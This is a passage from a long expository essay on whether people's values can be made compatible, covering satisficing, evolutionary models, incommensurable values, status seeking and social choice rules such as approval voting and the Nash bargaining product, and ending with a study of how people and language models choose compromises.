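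The larger problem is that nobody measured these players' aspirations. Suleiman assumed them, and he suggests that the fit in one study would improve if first players aspired to only 70 per cent of the money. He also says that his players care only about their own payoff. But the second player's standard depends on what the first player keeps, which is a comparison with someone else, although wanting to match another person is different from wanting to beat them.

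### Could single-minded people survive natural selection?

To support the commenter's claim about stability, a model would need to include inherited differences in how much weight people give to values such as food, safety, friendship and rank, and specify how success at each affects the number of offspring. It would have to show that a rare single-minded type can't spread among people with more balanced values, and that balanced types can displace single-minded ones.

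None of the models above does this. Every player in them pursues a single number, the payoff, and if the payoff stands for offspring, it already includes whatever food, safety and rank contribute. So the success of win-stay, lose-shift doesn't show whether single-minded people would do well.

A simple invented case shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that males of some species divide ten hours a day between feeding and fighting, and that they compete in pairs for two females. The male who fights longer wins both females, and if they fight equally long, each wins one. A male's number of offspring is his hours of feeding multiplied by the number of females he wins.

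A male who only fights never eats and therefore has no offspring, so the commenter is right that complete devotion to one thing can't last. But suppose every male fights for five hours and has five offspring. A rare male who fights for six hours wins both females and, with four hours left to feed, has eight offspring. Once six hours is normal, each male has only four offspring, and a rare male who fights for seven hours has six.

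If males fight for a whole number of hours, this continues until they all fight for nine hours. A male who then fights less wins no females, and one who fights for ten hours has no time to eat. Fighting for nine hours is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy, although it puts rank far above food.

The result is different if the two females' offspring go to the males in proportion to the hours each male spends fighting. The stable amount of fighting is then three hours and twenty minutes. So whether selection favours balance depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Where the winner takes all, natural selection may produce people who care about rank above nearly everything else.

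Natural selection needn't make animals better off. When every male fights for nine hours, each pair ties and each male has one offspring. If none fought, the pairs would still tie, and each male would have ten.

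## When everyone can have enough

People who settle for enough may still want things that they can't all have. Suppose four households share a well that gives 100 buckets of water a day. They need 20, 20, 25 and 30 buckets, which adds up to 95, so all of them can have enough. Suppose instead that each household would be content as long as it had more water than at least two of the others. This is a fairly modest wish, since nobody insists on having the most. Yet at least two households will be disappointed, however much water the well gives.

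People who always want more can still gain together. Suppose two sisters inherit ten bottles of wine and ten jars of honey and split both equally. One values a bottle at 3 and a jar at 1, and the other values a bottle at 1 and a jar at 3, so each sister's share is worth 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20 to her. If the first trades her five jars for her sister's five bottles, each has ten of what she likes best, worth 30 to her. Both are better off, though neither has enough, because each would still like her sister's share, which would bring her total to 40.

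Values can be compatible in a strong sense, when everyone can get enough, or in a weaker sense, when everyone can gain. The values of the households that only need water are compatible in the strong sense, and the sisters' values are compatible in the weaker sense. The values of the households that care about rank are compatible in neither sense, because one household can move up only if another moves down.

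### What stops people from all having enough

The simplest obstacle is scarcity. If the well supplies only 90 buckets, some household must go short or learn to need less. More water solves this problem, but it doesn't satisfy people who care about rank, as many seem to.

More water also wouldn't satisfy people's wishes about how others live, which even those who want very little for themselves may have. One LessWrong commenter suggested dividing the universe into equal parts and running each to suit one person, with trade between the parts. This would end many quarrels, but it wouldn't satisfy a woman who wants her neighbours to share her religion, or one who wants nobody to be tortured anywhere, including in a torturer's own part.

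In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that such wishes cause trouble even when people leave one another's private lives alone. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the libertine will read the book and the prude won't, even though both would have preferred the prude to be the one who reads it.

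Rising aspirations can undo an arrangement that once satisfied everyone. Suppose the well's output grows by 1 per cent a year, and what the households count as enough grows by 3 per cent. In the third year they want about 104 buckets, but the well produces only 103. A larger well would only postpone the shortage.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Many compromises depend on compensation. If two villages want the same meadow, one can take it and pay the other. This fails if both villages think no payment could make up for losing it.

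Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people react to trades of this kind. They described a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. People thought badly of him if he chose the other needs. Even if he saved the boy, they thought worse of him when he had taken a long time to decide. In another version, he had to choose between two equally sick boys, and people thought better of him when he took a long time.

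So people can object to someone merely considering a trade. But condemning a fictional administrator requires no sacrifice, and real hospitals set budgets every year that leave some patients untreated. Most of us tolerate this as long as nobody puts a price on a particular child's life. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people dislike making such trades openly than that they never make them.

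In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested the effect of offering compensation in a real conflict. They asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up something many of them considered sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some people read only about this concession. Others read that their side would also receive a material benefit, or that the other side would give up something sacred of its own.

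Among people who thought that no benefit could justify the concession, adding a material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while a sacrifice by the other side reduced both. So their opponents could make an effective offer that an outsider with only money could not. But supporting violence less is far from accepting a deal, and nobody in the study had to live with one.

Untradeable values don't always clash. A man who would never sell his grandfather's Bible can live next door to a woman who would never work on a Saturday. They would conflict only if both refused to give up the same thing.

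If the philosopher Joseph Raz is right, teaching people to put a price on everything would remove conflict between them by taking away something they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes his example of being offered a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Raz thought you would be indignant, partly because being a companion involves refusing to compare companionship with money. In his view, people who take the money choose another kind of life, which may be a good one but can't include that kind of companionship. He didn't conclude that companionship is worth more than any amount of money, because then their choice would be a mistake.

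The philosopher Ruth Chang objected that, on this account, whether two things can be compared depends on which social conventions a person has joined. That seems odd as a claim about value, though it may well be true of what people will agree to.

### When one person's values have no common measure

Raz also described a person choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a small improvement to the legal career, such as an extra $1,000 a year, would make it better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

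Some philosophers doubt that any options are like this. Perhaps one career is better and we don't know enough to tell which, or perhaps "better" is vague, like "bald", so borderline cases have no definite answer. Chang thinks the careers can be compared but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls "on a par".

Whether we can justify choosing either career depends on what rationality requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can't justify either one if we may choose only an option that is at least as good as every alternative. Sen proposed requiring only that no alternative be better, which both careers satisfy. A satisficer can also justify either career, as long as it is good enough.

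Simon's rule works well in such cases. It sets a separate aspiration level for each thing that matters, so nobody has to work out how many dollars a free evening is worth.

Settling also protects people from switching repeatedly until they are worse off. Suppose a clarinettist who once turned down a legal career will now switch careers whenever the new one isn't worse than her current one. She might leave music for a slightly worse legal career than the one she turned down, and then leave that for a slightly worse musical career than her original one. No single switch looks like a mistake, but enough of them could leave her much worse off. If she settles for her original career because it is good enough, she never makes the first switch.

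But the difficulty returns if no option is good enough in every respect. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime who could either join the Free French Forces in England or stay at home with his mother, who depended on him, but could not do both. Simon would expect him to lower a standard, but to decide which standard to lower, the student would have to weigh his country against his mother.

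People who have enough can also regret what they gave up. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that regret can be reasonable after a correct choice, because what we lose may be a different kind of thing from what we gain. Thomas Hurka replied that regret doesn't require different kinds of value. If we give one person ten units of pleasure when we could have given another person five, we have chosen the greater pleasure, but we can still be sorry that the other person got none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) accepts that this explains why we feel regret, but doubts that it explains the sense of a moral loss.

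On either account, regret doesn't show that a person failed to get enough. A contented clarinettist may sometimes wish she had also been a lawyer without wanting to leave the orchestra.

### Is it reasonable to settle for enough?

If people settle only because they are making a mistake, they might stop once they notice it, and any harmony that depended on their settling would end. Philosophers dispute whether settling for enough is reasonable in itself or only a useful shortcut, and this gives their dispute some practical importance.

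Simon defended settling for enough as suitable for people with limited time and knowledge. Michael Slote went further in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). He imagined someone who has had a good lunch and, that afternoon, has a fridge of free snacks beside the desk. This person would enjoy a snack and isn't dieting or too busy to eat, but feels fine without one and doesn't take one. Slote thought this could be perfectly reasonable.

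Searching takes no effort here, so limits on time or knowledge can't explain the choice. An obvious objection is that if a snack would make the afternoon better and nothing counts against it, there is no reason to refuse it. Slote's defenders answer that moderation can be a virtue, and that a moderate person needs no further reason to turn the snack down. A critic could insist that the person must be avoiding some hidden drawback, such as the trouble of opening the fridge, but that would again be deciding afterwards what someone was maximising.

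Slote seems right that such a person isn't obviously irrational. It's a separate question whether many people are like this when offered something more important than a snack, and the surveys about ideal incomes are the closest we have to an answer.

He also applied the idea to morality. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and many think we should always do whatever has the best results. This is very demanding. Someone who could save a life by giving away a month's pay would do wrong by keeping it, and the same would be true next month. Satisficing consequentialists say instead that an action is permissible if its results are good enough.

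Bradley (2006) objects in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* that this view lets people go out of their way to prevent something better. In the village with the well, for example, all four households have enough and a neighbour is about to water her orchard with the five buckets left over. If the results are good enough either way, the view permits a passer-by to pour that water into the road, even though he gains nothing by it.

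Some satisficers allow a person to do less than the best only if the best would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that this version fails too. Richard Yetter Chappell proposes limiting how much effort morality can require, but requiring people to do as much good as they can with the effort they make. The passer-by would then be acting wrongly, since carrying the buckets to the orchard would be no harder than emptying them. But holding back from hitting someone can take more willpower than hitting him, so a limit on effort might excuse hitting him. Slater also rejects Chappell's version in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*.

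These objections concern what we may do to other people, so they don't apply to a person who leaves a free snack in the fridge and deprives nobody. But they do count against treating "everyone has enough" as a complete standard for a society, because that standard gives no reason to use the spare water well.

### More ladders, or different wants

Some of Goetz's readers proposed separate status ladders as a way to satisfy positional wants. The economist David Friedman said Harvard worked rather like this when he was a student. Students who loved drama thought they were the most important people there, and students who loved politics thought the same of themselves.

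How much this helps depends on how high people want to rank. If 100 people are ranked together, only one can be first. If they split into ten clubs of ten, ten people can each be first in their own club. But if everyone wants to be in the top half, splitting up makes no difference, because half of each club's members are still in its bottom half.

The clubs help more if people can join several and care only about the one where they do best. If skill at one thing were unrelated to skill at another, a person who joined five clubs would have only a 1 in 32 chance of being in the bottom half of all of them. A person who wanted an even chance of being in the top 1 per cent of at least one club would have to join 69.

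In practice some people are good at many things and others at few, so these figures understate how many people would miss out. Having separate rankings for different skills also does little for the best juggler in town if everyone admires surgeons more. And an actor who wants politicians to admire him won't be satisfied by other actors' admiration.

One commenter imagined a woman with a second-rate collection of Fabergé eggs who decides that growing roses is what matters. She is happier, but only because she has changed what she values, so Goetz could say that her original want remains unsatisfied.

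Others suggested surrounding everyone with artificial people to outrank. If the artificial people minded being at the bottom, the problem would only move to them. If they didn't mind anything, someone who wanted to be above other people might find outranking them no more satisfying than beating a computer at chess.

A more promising reply was that status seekers often want something else, such as respect or safety, and think they need rank to get it. We could test this by giving a person respect and safety and seeing whether she still minded being second. If she didn't, she wanted rank only as a means. Goetz argued that some people would still mind, and that saying they "really" want something else denies that status is a value at all.

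He was willing to consider that such people had formed a bad habit and could learn to think of status differently. But he argued that a machine that taught them to do so would not be giving them what they value. He also thought it would be strange to take great care to keep the machine's goals from changing while letting it correct ours.

Goetz is right to distinguish satisfying people's wants from changing them. If changing wants counted as satisfying them, all values would be compatible, because we could always persuade people to want whatever they already had. But parents, schools and advertisers constantly change people's values, so leaving everyone's values untouched isn't really possible.

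How a want changes also matters. A woman who wants a promotion so that her father will respect her may stop wanting it when she learns that he already does. She has lost a false belief but nothing she valued for its own sake. If she understood all this and still wanted to be above her colleagues, talking her out of it would mean giving up on satisfying that want, even if she thanked us afterwards.

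### How much people's priorities differ

Large surveys suggest that people in different countries have fairly similar priorities. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Shalom Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the Maximization Scale) and Anat Bardi examined surveys of teachers and students in more than fifty countries and broader samples from thirteen. Caring for people close to them, thinking for themselves and caring about everyone's welfare usually came near the top of respondents' priorities. Power, which in these surveys includes status and control over others, usually came near the bottom.

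If we take these answers at face value, most people don't resemble Goetz's celebrities. But people may not like to admit that they want status, and a minority may want it more than anything even if the average is low. A few such people can cause a lot of conflict, especially if they are powerful.

Ronald Fischer and Schwartz later found that values varied much more within countries than between them. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Paul Hanel and colleagues (2019) measured how much countries, age groups, religions and other groups overlapped in their answers about values, moral attitudes and trust, using data from about 86,000 people. On average, two groups overlapped by more than 90 per cent. For comparison, two bell curves overlap by about 90 per cent when their averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

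This is good evidence against the idea that whole countries have incompatible values, but it doesn't show that individuals agree. Suppose that in each of two villages, half the people want the church bells to ring at dawn and half want silence. The two villages' preferences overlap completely, yet everyone disagrees with half their village.

People can also share a value but disagree about what it requires. In another study, Hanel and colleagues asked students in Brazil, India and Britain what behaviour they associated with particular values. The examples differed somewhat between countries, although students could usually recognise which value an example from another country stood for. Even people who agree completely may compete, as when two couples who both put their children first want the last place at the same school.

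### Must evolved interests conflict?

Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who worked with Peter Todd to simulate how people search for a partner, thinks people have deep conflicts of interest. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, Miller (2022) argues that evolution has given people interests that only partly overlap, so an artificial intelligence could not serve "humans in general". Even a robot working for one household can't please two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's all the time.

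One of the theories he mentions, kin selection, shows why we should expect some conflict even in a loving family. It holds that natural selection favours helping relatives because they share our genes. A mother is equally related to her two children, but each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Robert Trivers worked out the consequences in 1974. Suppose a spoonful of food would benefit a girl by b and her brother by c. Selection favours a mother who gives it to the girl if b is greater than c, but it favours a girl who tries to get it if b is greater than half of c. If b is 3 and c is 4, selection favours a mother who gives the spoonful to the boy and a girl who tries to take it.

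The conflict depends on food being scarce. If the boy is already full, c is zero and both mother and daughter do best if the girl eats. So kin selection predicts conflict in some circumstances and agreement in others. Natural selection has also produced some wants that can be fully satisfied, such as thirst.

A reader named Charlie replied to Miller that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, such as curing a person dying of cancer. He thought a machine should do such things and not attempt the impossible, such as satisfying everyone's wish to dominate others.

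Miller agreed in principle but thought it was becoming harder to find changes that please nearly everyone, because so many values have become political. He said that billions of people believe death is natural and good, and might consider a machine evil if it invented regenerative medicine, though he cited no survey to support this. People who hold this belief could refuse the treatment themselves and still let others have it, so their values conflict with a patient's only if they want nobody to have it.

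Miller also acknowledged that people in most cultures agree that murder is worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade. His argument is strong against the hope that everyone could be fully satisfied on every question, but much weaker against the more modest hope that everyone could have enough of most things, since interests that partly diverge also partly overlap.

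### Compromise in a world of plenty

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how well the far future could go, gives reasons to think it is only partly true that abundance makes compromise easier.

Forethought suggests that much of today's agreement is about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both favour curing diseases. Once the diseases are gone, one of them might want to create beings in permanent bliss, with hardly any desires, and the other would see little point in it. People whose values lead to similar choices now may want very different things when they can pursue those values much further.

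Plenty also changes which wants matter most. People who have had enough food and comfort will spend the rest of their money on whatever they still want more of, which could be helping others or owning more galaxies than a rival. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. It treats this as weak evidence that people wouldn't become much more generous if they were much richer.

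Even so, people with different values could gain enormously from trade. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority could have all the others within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted.

The result depends on the kind of want. To see why, suppose two people share something, and we compare what each gets from their share with what each would get from having all of it.

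| What the two people want | What each gets, as a share of their ideal |
|---|---|
| One has enough with 1 per cent, and the other always wants more | 100% and 99% |
| Both always want more of the same thing, and they split it equally | 50% and 50% |
| Both always want more but prefer different parts, like the sisters | 75% and 75% |
| Both always want more, and the same thing can serve both fully | 100% and 100% |

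Forethought calls something that serves two values at once a "hybrid good". For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society that is both blissful and wise. But Forethought thinks hybrid goods are unlikely to help much when each group always wants more and has a very particular idea of how best to use resources.

Similar values can make people's wants harder to satisfy together. Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different gods, so no single temple would satisfy both. Claudia mainly cares about the environment, so Annie may find it easier to reach a deal with her than with Bob. This is another reason not to infer from similar survey answers that people's wants are compatible.

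Forethought asks whether the future will achieve most of the value it possibly could. By that high standard, a future in which everyone was content might still count as a failure. But Forethought also says that satisfying people with satiable wants would take only a tiny share of the universe's resources, and it recommends doing so.

However, even people who are easily satisfied can be threatened. In one of the essay's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her what she wants. Even if there is enough for both of them and Bob wants nothing for himself, he has to give in to Alice or let the animals suffer. How well each of them does therefore depends on what Alice could do if they failed to agree.

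## Voting and bargaining rules for combining values

People who can't all have enough may still need to agree on something. Aggregation rules turn many people's values or preferences into one decision or ranking. Majority voting is the most familiar of these rules, but it can fail to give an answer with as few as three people.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Rosa, Sam and Tess share an office with one radio, which can play station A, B or C.

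| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | A | B | C |
| Sam | B | C | A |
| Tess | C | A | B |

Rosa and Tess prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Rosa and Sam prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But Sam and Tess prefer C to A, so whichever one is playing, two of the three people would vote to change it.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer rule can't remove every problem of this kind. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. Ju (2010), in *Collective Choice for Simple Preferences*, sets out his conditions, which are roughly these:

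- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The group's ranking is consistent. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- No single person's preferences always decide.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.

Each condition looks reasonable, but no rule meets all five when there are three or more options. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* calls the three-voter cycle the most famous illustration of the theorem. The cycle shows only that majority voting can be inconsistent, so it doesn't prove the theorem.

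Other rules break other conditions. Suppose five people each give 2 points to their favourite station and 1 to the next. Three rank the stations A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. The two then decide that C is the worst and change their ranking to B, A, C. Now A wins with 8 points to B's 7. The winner has changed from B to A although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better, so the points rule breaks the last condition.

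Requiring less consistency doesn't help much. If only the group's strict preferences have to be consistent, not its ties, then according to Ju, the rules that meet the other conditions give power to an oligarchy, a set of people who together can decide for the group and who each have a veto.

### Sorting options instead of ranking them

Now suppose the three colleagues don't mind which station is on as long as they can bear it. Rosa can bear A and B, Sam can bear only B, and Tess can bear only C. Economists call such preferences dichotomous, because they sort options only into acceptable and unacceptable. Two people accept B and only one accepts each of the others, so B wins.

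Preferences like these can't produce a majority cycle, however many people and stations there are. When a group compares A with B, anyone who accepts both or neither has no preference between them. A's lead over B is therefore the number of people who accept A minus the number who accept B. This means the majority ranks options by how many people accept them, and a ranking by number can't contain a cycle.

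Inada (1964), in *A Note on the Simple Majority Decision Rule*, showed that majority voting is consistent if everyone has at most two levels of preference, which is one of several conditions that ensure consistency. Majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions except the first, which requires a rule to work for every possible ranking.

Inada also found a second condition under which majority voting ranks options consistently, even when people have more than two levels of preference. The options must fall into two fixed groups, such as the candidates of two parties, and each voter must prefer every option in one group to every option in the other, though voters may differ on which group they prefer. The number of voters must also be odd. With an even number, the ranking can be inconsistent. For example, if four people rank the options X, Y, Z, and four others like Y and Z equally and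 X least, X ties with both Y and Z, although Y beats Z by four votes to none.

For dichotomous preferences, majority voting is also nearly the only good rule. Ju considers rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, never count extra support against an option, and always give a consistent ranking. If people's possible preferences are varied enough, the only such rules are majority voting and a useless one that declares every option tied.

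In approval voting, people vote for as many options as they like, and the option with the most votes wins. In *Approval Voting*, Brams and Fishburn (1978) compared it with other systems in which people cast one ballot without ranking the candidates. They proved that if preferences are dichotomous, meaning that each voter divides the candidates into a better and a worse group and is indifferent within each, approval voting is the only one of these systems that always elects a candidate whom no other would beat by a majority.

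When people can vote for only one option, the winner can be one that most of them can't bear. Suppose six of ten colleagues can bear only A or B, and the other four can bear only C. If the six split their votes equally, C wins with four votes to three each for A and B. Under approval voting, people can vote for every option they can bear, so A and B would get six votes each.

### When honesty pays

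Approval voting also gives people with dichotomous preferences no reason to lie. If Rosa likes A and B equally and prefers both to C, she does best by voting for just A and B. Leaving out either one, or adding C, could let C win.

This is consistent with a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. They showed that with three or more possible winners, any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards lying. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) explains that their theorem assumes strict rankings, so it doesn't apply to people who only approve or disapprove. With suitable tie-breaking, these voters also have no reason to lie when they elect a fixed-size committee by choosing the candidates with the most approvals.

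Suppose, however, that Rosa can bear B but secretly prefers A. If she votes only for A, each station gets one vote. Say the colleagues break the tie by drawing lots, and that A is worth 1 to her, B is worth b and C is worth 0. The draw is worth (1 + b)/3 to her, which is more than b if b is less than 1/2, so she gains by lying if B is less than half as good as A. If the office breaks ties alphabetically, A wins and she gains even if B is nearly as good.

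Approval voting therefore resists manipulation only if people's preferences really are dichotomous. People who are willing to settle but would still gain from a better station have a reason to hide that willingness.

There is some evidence that this matters in practice. *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (2020) cites a 2015 laboratory study by Bassi with students at New York University. The study suggested that voting for one candidate was less open to manipulation than approval voting and better for the group as a whole. The theorems about approval voting could still be correct, since they don't cover voters who like some acceptable candidates more than others.

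### What a yes or no leaves out

Approval ballots don't record which acceptable option a person prefers, or which unacceptable one they mind least. *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice* (2014) gives an example in which 100 members of a decision-making body consider two proposals.

| Members | Prefer | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | a | Only a |
| 35 | b | Both |
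| 40 | b | Neither |

Sixty members accept a and only 35 accept b, so a wins on approvals. Yet 75 of the 100 prefer b.

If we count doing nothing as a third option, the cycle returns. Proposal a beats doing nothing by 60 votes to 40, doing nothing beats b by 65 to 35, and b beats a by 75 to 25. Something similar happened in a referendum in the Swiss canton of Bern in 2004. The 2014 paper's method would adopt neither proposal here, which spares the 40 members who accept neither but disappoints the 60 who accept a.

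More basically, approval voting doesn't ensure that everyone gets something. In the office with one radio, station B plays all day and Tess never hears a station she can bear. Her vote counts as one of three, whether she finds B mildly annoying or has to leave the room.

### Four rules for two people

We need numbers as well as rankings to account for how much people gain or lose. Say Nadia and Tom are choosing a flat to share. The flat by the sea is worth 10 to her and 1 to him, and the flat in town is worth 5 to each. If they don't agree, they both get 0.

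| Rule | Sea flat (10, 1) | Town flat (5, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 11 | 10 | Sea |
| Highest Nash product | 10 | 25 | Town |
| Best result for whoever is worse off | 1 | 5 | Town |
| Everyone gets at least 4 | Only Nadia does | Both do | Town |

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies together each person's gain over having no agreement. Economists use it to model bargaining.

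The rules require different information about Nadia and Tom. To use the sum, we must know how a point on Nadia's scale compares with a point on Tom's. If we measured Nadia's satisfaction on a scale with half as many points, the sea flat would score 5 + 1 = 6 and the town flat 2.5 + 5 = 7.5. The sum would then favour the town flat, although nobody's feelings had changed.

Halving Nadia's scale doesn't change which flat the Nash product selects, because it halves the score of both. But the result does depend on what each person would get without an agreement. Suppose Nadia could stay in her present home, which is worth 4 to her. She would then gain 6 from the sea flat and 1 from the town flat, so the products would be 6 × 1 = 6 and 1 × 5 = 5, and the rule would now select the sea flat. Nadia does better because she has less to lose if they fail to agree. Alice's threat to mistreat animals would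 also help her under this rule, because it would make failing to agree worse for Bob.

To help whoever is worse off, we have to compare people's levels of satisfaction. If each of Tom's points were worth ten of Nadia's, the sea flat would give them 10 each and the town flat would give her 5 and him 50. The rule would then choose the sea flat.

Letting each person say what is enough for them seems to avoid such comparisons, but people can gain by exaggerating. If Nadia insists on 6 and Tom honestly asks for 4, neither flat satisfies both, and Tom may be the one to give way.

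Suppose both really need at least 6. Simon's rule that an option must satisfy everyone then rules out both flats. They could keep looking, or choose the flat that satisfies more people, which is the sea flat. It satisfies Nadia but leaves Tom with 1. So counting satisfied people favours the town flat when the threshold is 4 and the sea flat when it is 6.

They could also lower their threshold together until some flat satisfies both. The town flat does so at a threshold of 5. This method is equivalent to the rule of helping whoever is worse off, so it requires the same comparison between the two people.

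The other rules still select an outcome when nobody can have enough, but they differ in who loses out. Maximizing the sum can leave a person worse off than with no agreement if others gain more than that person loses. As a bargaining rule, the Nash product applies only to agreements from which everyone gains, so if there are none, everyone keeps what they had. Helping whoever is worse off can require others to give up a lot. That rule selects 2 each for two people over 1 for one and 100 for the other, while the Nash product selects the unequal option.

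Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, point out that the sum, the Nash product and helping the worst-off belong to one family. In its usual form, the family scores an option by

Σ u_i^(1−α) / (1 − α)

Here u_i is what person i gets, and α measures how much the rule favours equality. At α = 0 the formula is the sum. As α approaches 1 it ranks options as the Nash product does, and as α grows without limit it depends only on whoever is worst off. For Nadia and Tom, the choice switches to the town flat once α passes about 0.22. So if someone prefers the town flat, we can tell that they care somewhat about equality, but not which of these rules they follow.

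### Taking turns

The three colleagues could give Tess some of what she wants by dividing the day between stations. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong studied such arrangements in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* (2005). They measured each person's benefit by the share of time given to options that person accepts. The shares can also represent chances in a lottery.

They first considered a rule that uses only the most widely accepted options, and divides the time equally between them if several tie. This rule treats all people alike and all options alike, and nobody gains by lying. It is also efficient, meaning that no other division of the time would help one person without hurting another. But B still plays all day under this rule.

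One remedy is to guarantee each of n people at least 1/n of the time, so that Tess would hear C for a third of the day. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that no rule can offer this guarantee and keep all the properties above. Nor can a rule keep them all if it guarantees each person a share equal to the fraction of options they accept. Bogomolnaia and colleagues also conjectured that no rule that is both efficient and proof against lying can guarantee everyone even a tiny share, and they proved a weaker version.

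The Nash product rule divides the time so that the product of people's shares is as large as possible. In Tess's office, that means playing B for two thirds of the day and C for one third. The rule is efficient and always gives each of n people at least 1/n of the time, so someone can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences.

Suppose four people share a radio with stations A, B and C. Vera accepts A and B, Will accepts A and C, Xavier accepts only B, and Yuki accepts only C. If all are honest, maximizing the Nash product gives B and C half the day each, so everyone hears a station they accept for half the day. If Vera claims to accept only A, then A and C get three eighths of the day each and B gets a quarter. Vera now hears a station she actually accepts for five eighths of the day, while Xavier's share falls from half to a quarter.

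Vera gains by lying even though her preferences are dichotomous. So even if everyone had a clear threshold for what is enough, a group would have to choose between fully protecting its minorities and removing every reason to lie.

### Which compromise people prefer

Moore and colleagues also tested whether people prefer the sum or the Nash product. They asked American adults recruited online to imagine that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals. Each would benefit three groups of equal size, and participants had to choose the "best compromise".

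In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal 2 has the highest sum, and proposal 3 has the highest Nash product. In other versions the proposals shortened waiting or travel times, or added years of life.

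The two rules disagreed in only 162 of the 19,657 scenarios built from benefits of 1, 51 and 101. The researchers drew 18 of these 162 at random and compared them with 11 scenarios in which the rules favoured the same proposal. Some participants saw only numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both. Each version had 102 participants, who each answered four scenarios.

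| What people saw | Chose the Nash product's proposal when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's proposal when the rules disagreed | Chose the favoured proposal when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |

Someone guessing would be right a third of the time in each column. People showed a large preference for the Nash product's proposal over the sum's in every version, even when they saw only the chart designed to represent the sum. This preference also appeared in a second set of scenarios, with benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101.

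This is strong evidence that participants didn't simply add up the benefits, but weaker evidence that they followed the Nash product. People who saw only numbers chose the Nash product's proposal more often when the rules disagreed than when they agreed, which is odd if they were following it. Some may just have been looking for equal shares.

Moore and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing the Nash product with a rule that adds up the benefits and subtracts a penalty for gaps between groups. Where the two rules differed, people preferred the Nash product's proposal. But when the researchers weighted the penalty at 0.2 or 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the two rules agreed in every scenario, so the experiment couldn't show which one people preferred. People also preferred the Nash product's proposals to those that did most for the worst-off group. Most participants therefore seem to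 favor something between maximizing the total benefit and maximizing the benefit to the worst-off group.

The question may have influenced the answers, because to many people a "compromise" means that everyone gives up something. Participants might have answered differently if the researchers had asked which proposal would do the most good. The participants were also unusually good at reading charts, since only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed the qualifying test. None of them stood to gain or lose from the proposals.

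How often the choice of rule matters depends on the cases being judged. Moore and colleagues applied the sum and the Nash product to three existing collections of moral judgements, and the results differed in about 1.5 per cent of cases or fewer. In one case where they differed, Owen sends flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name to patch up the couple's relationship. The researchers treated considerations such as loyalty and honesty as if they were groups of people with different interests. The result was against sending the flowers under the sum and in favour under the Nash product.

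They also gave the health scenarios to language models, including a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and a February 2024 version of Claude 3 Opus. When the rules selected different proposals, both of these models chose the Nash product's proposal about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for people across all versions. GPT-4 never chose the sum's proposal. Newer models may answer differently.

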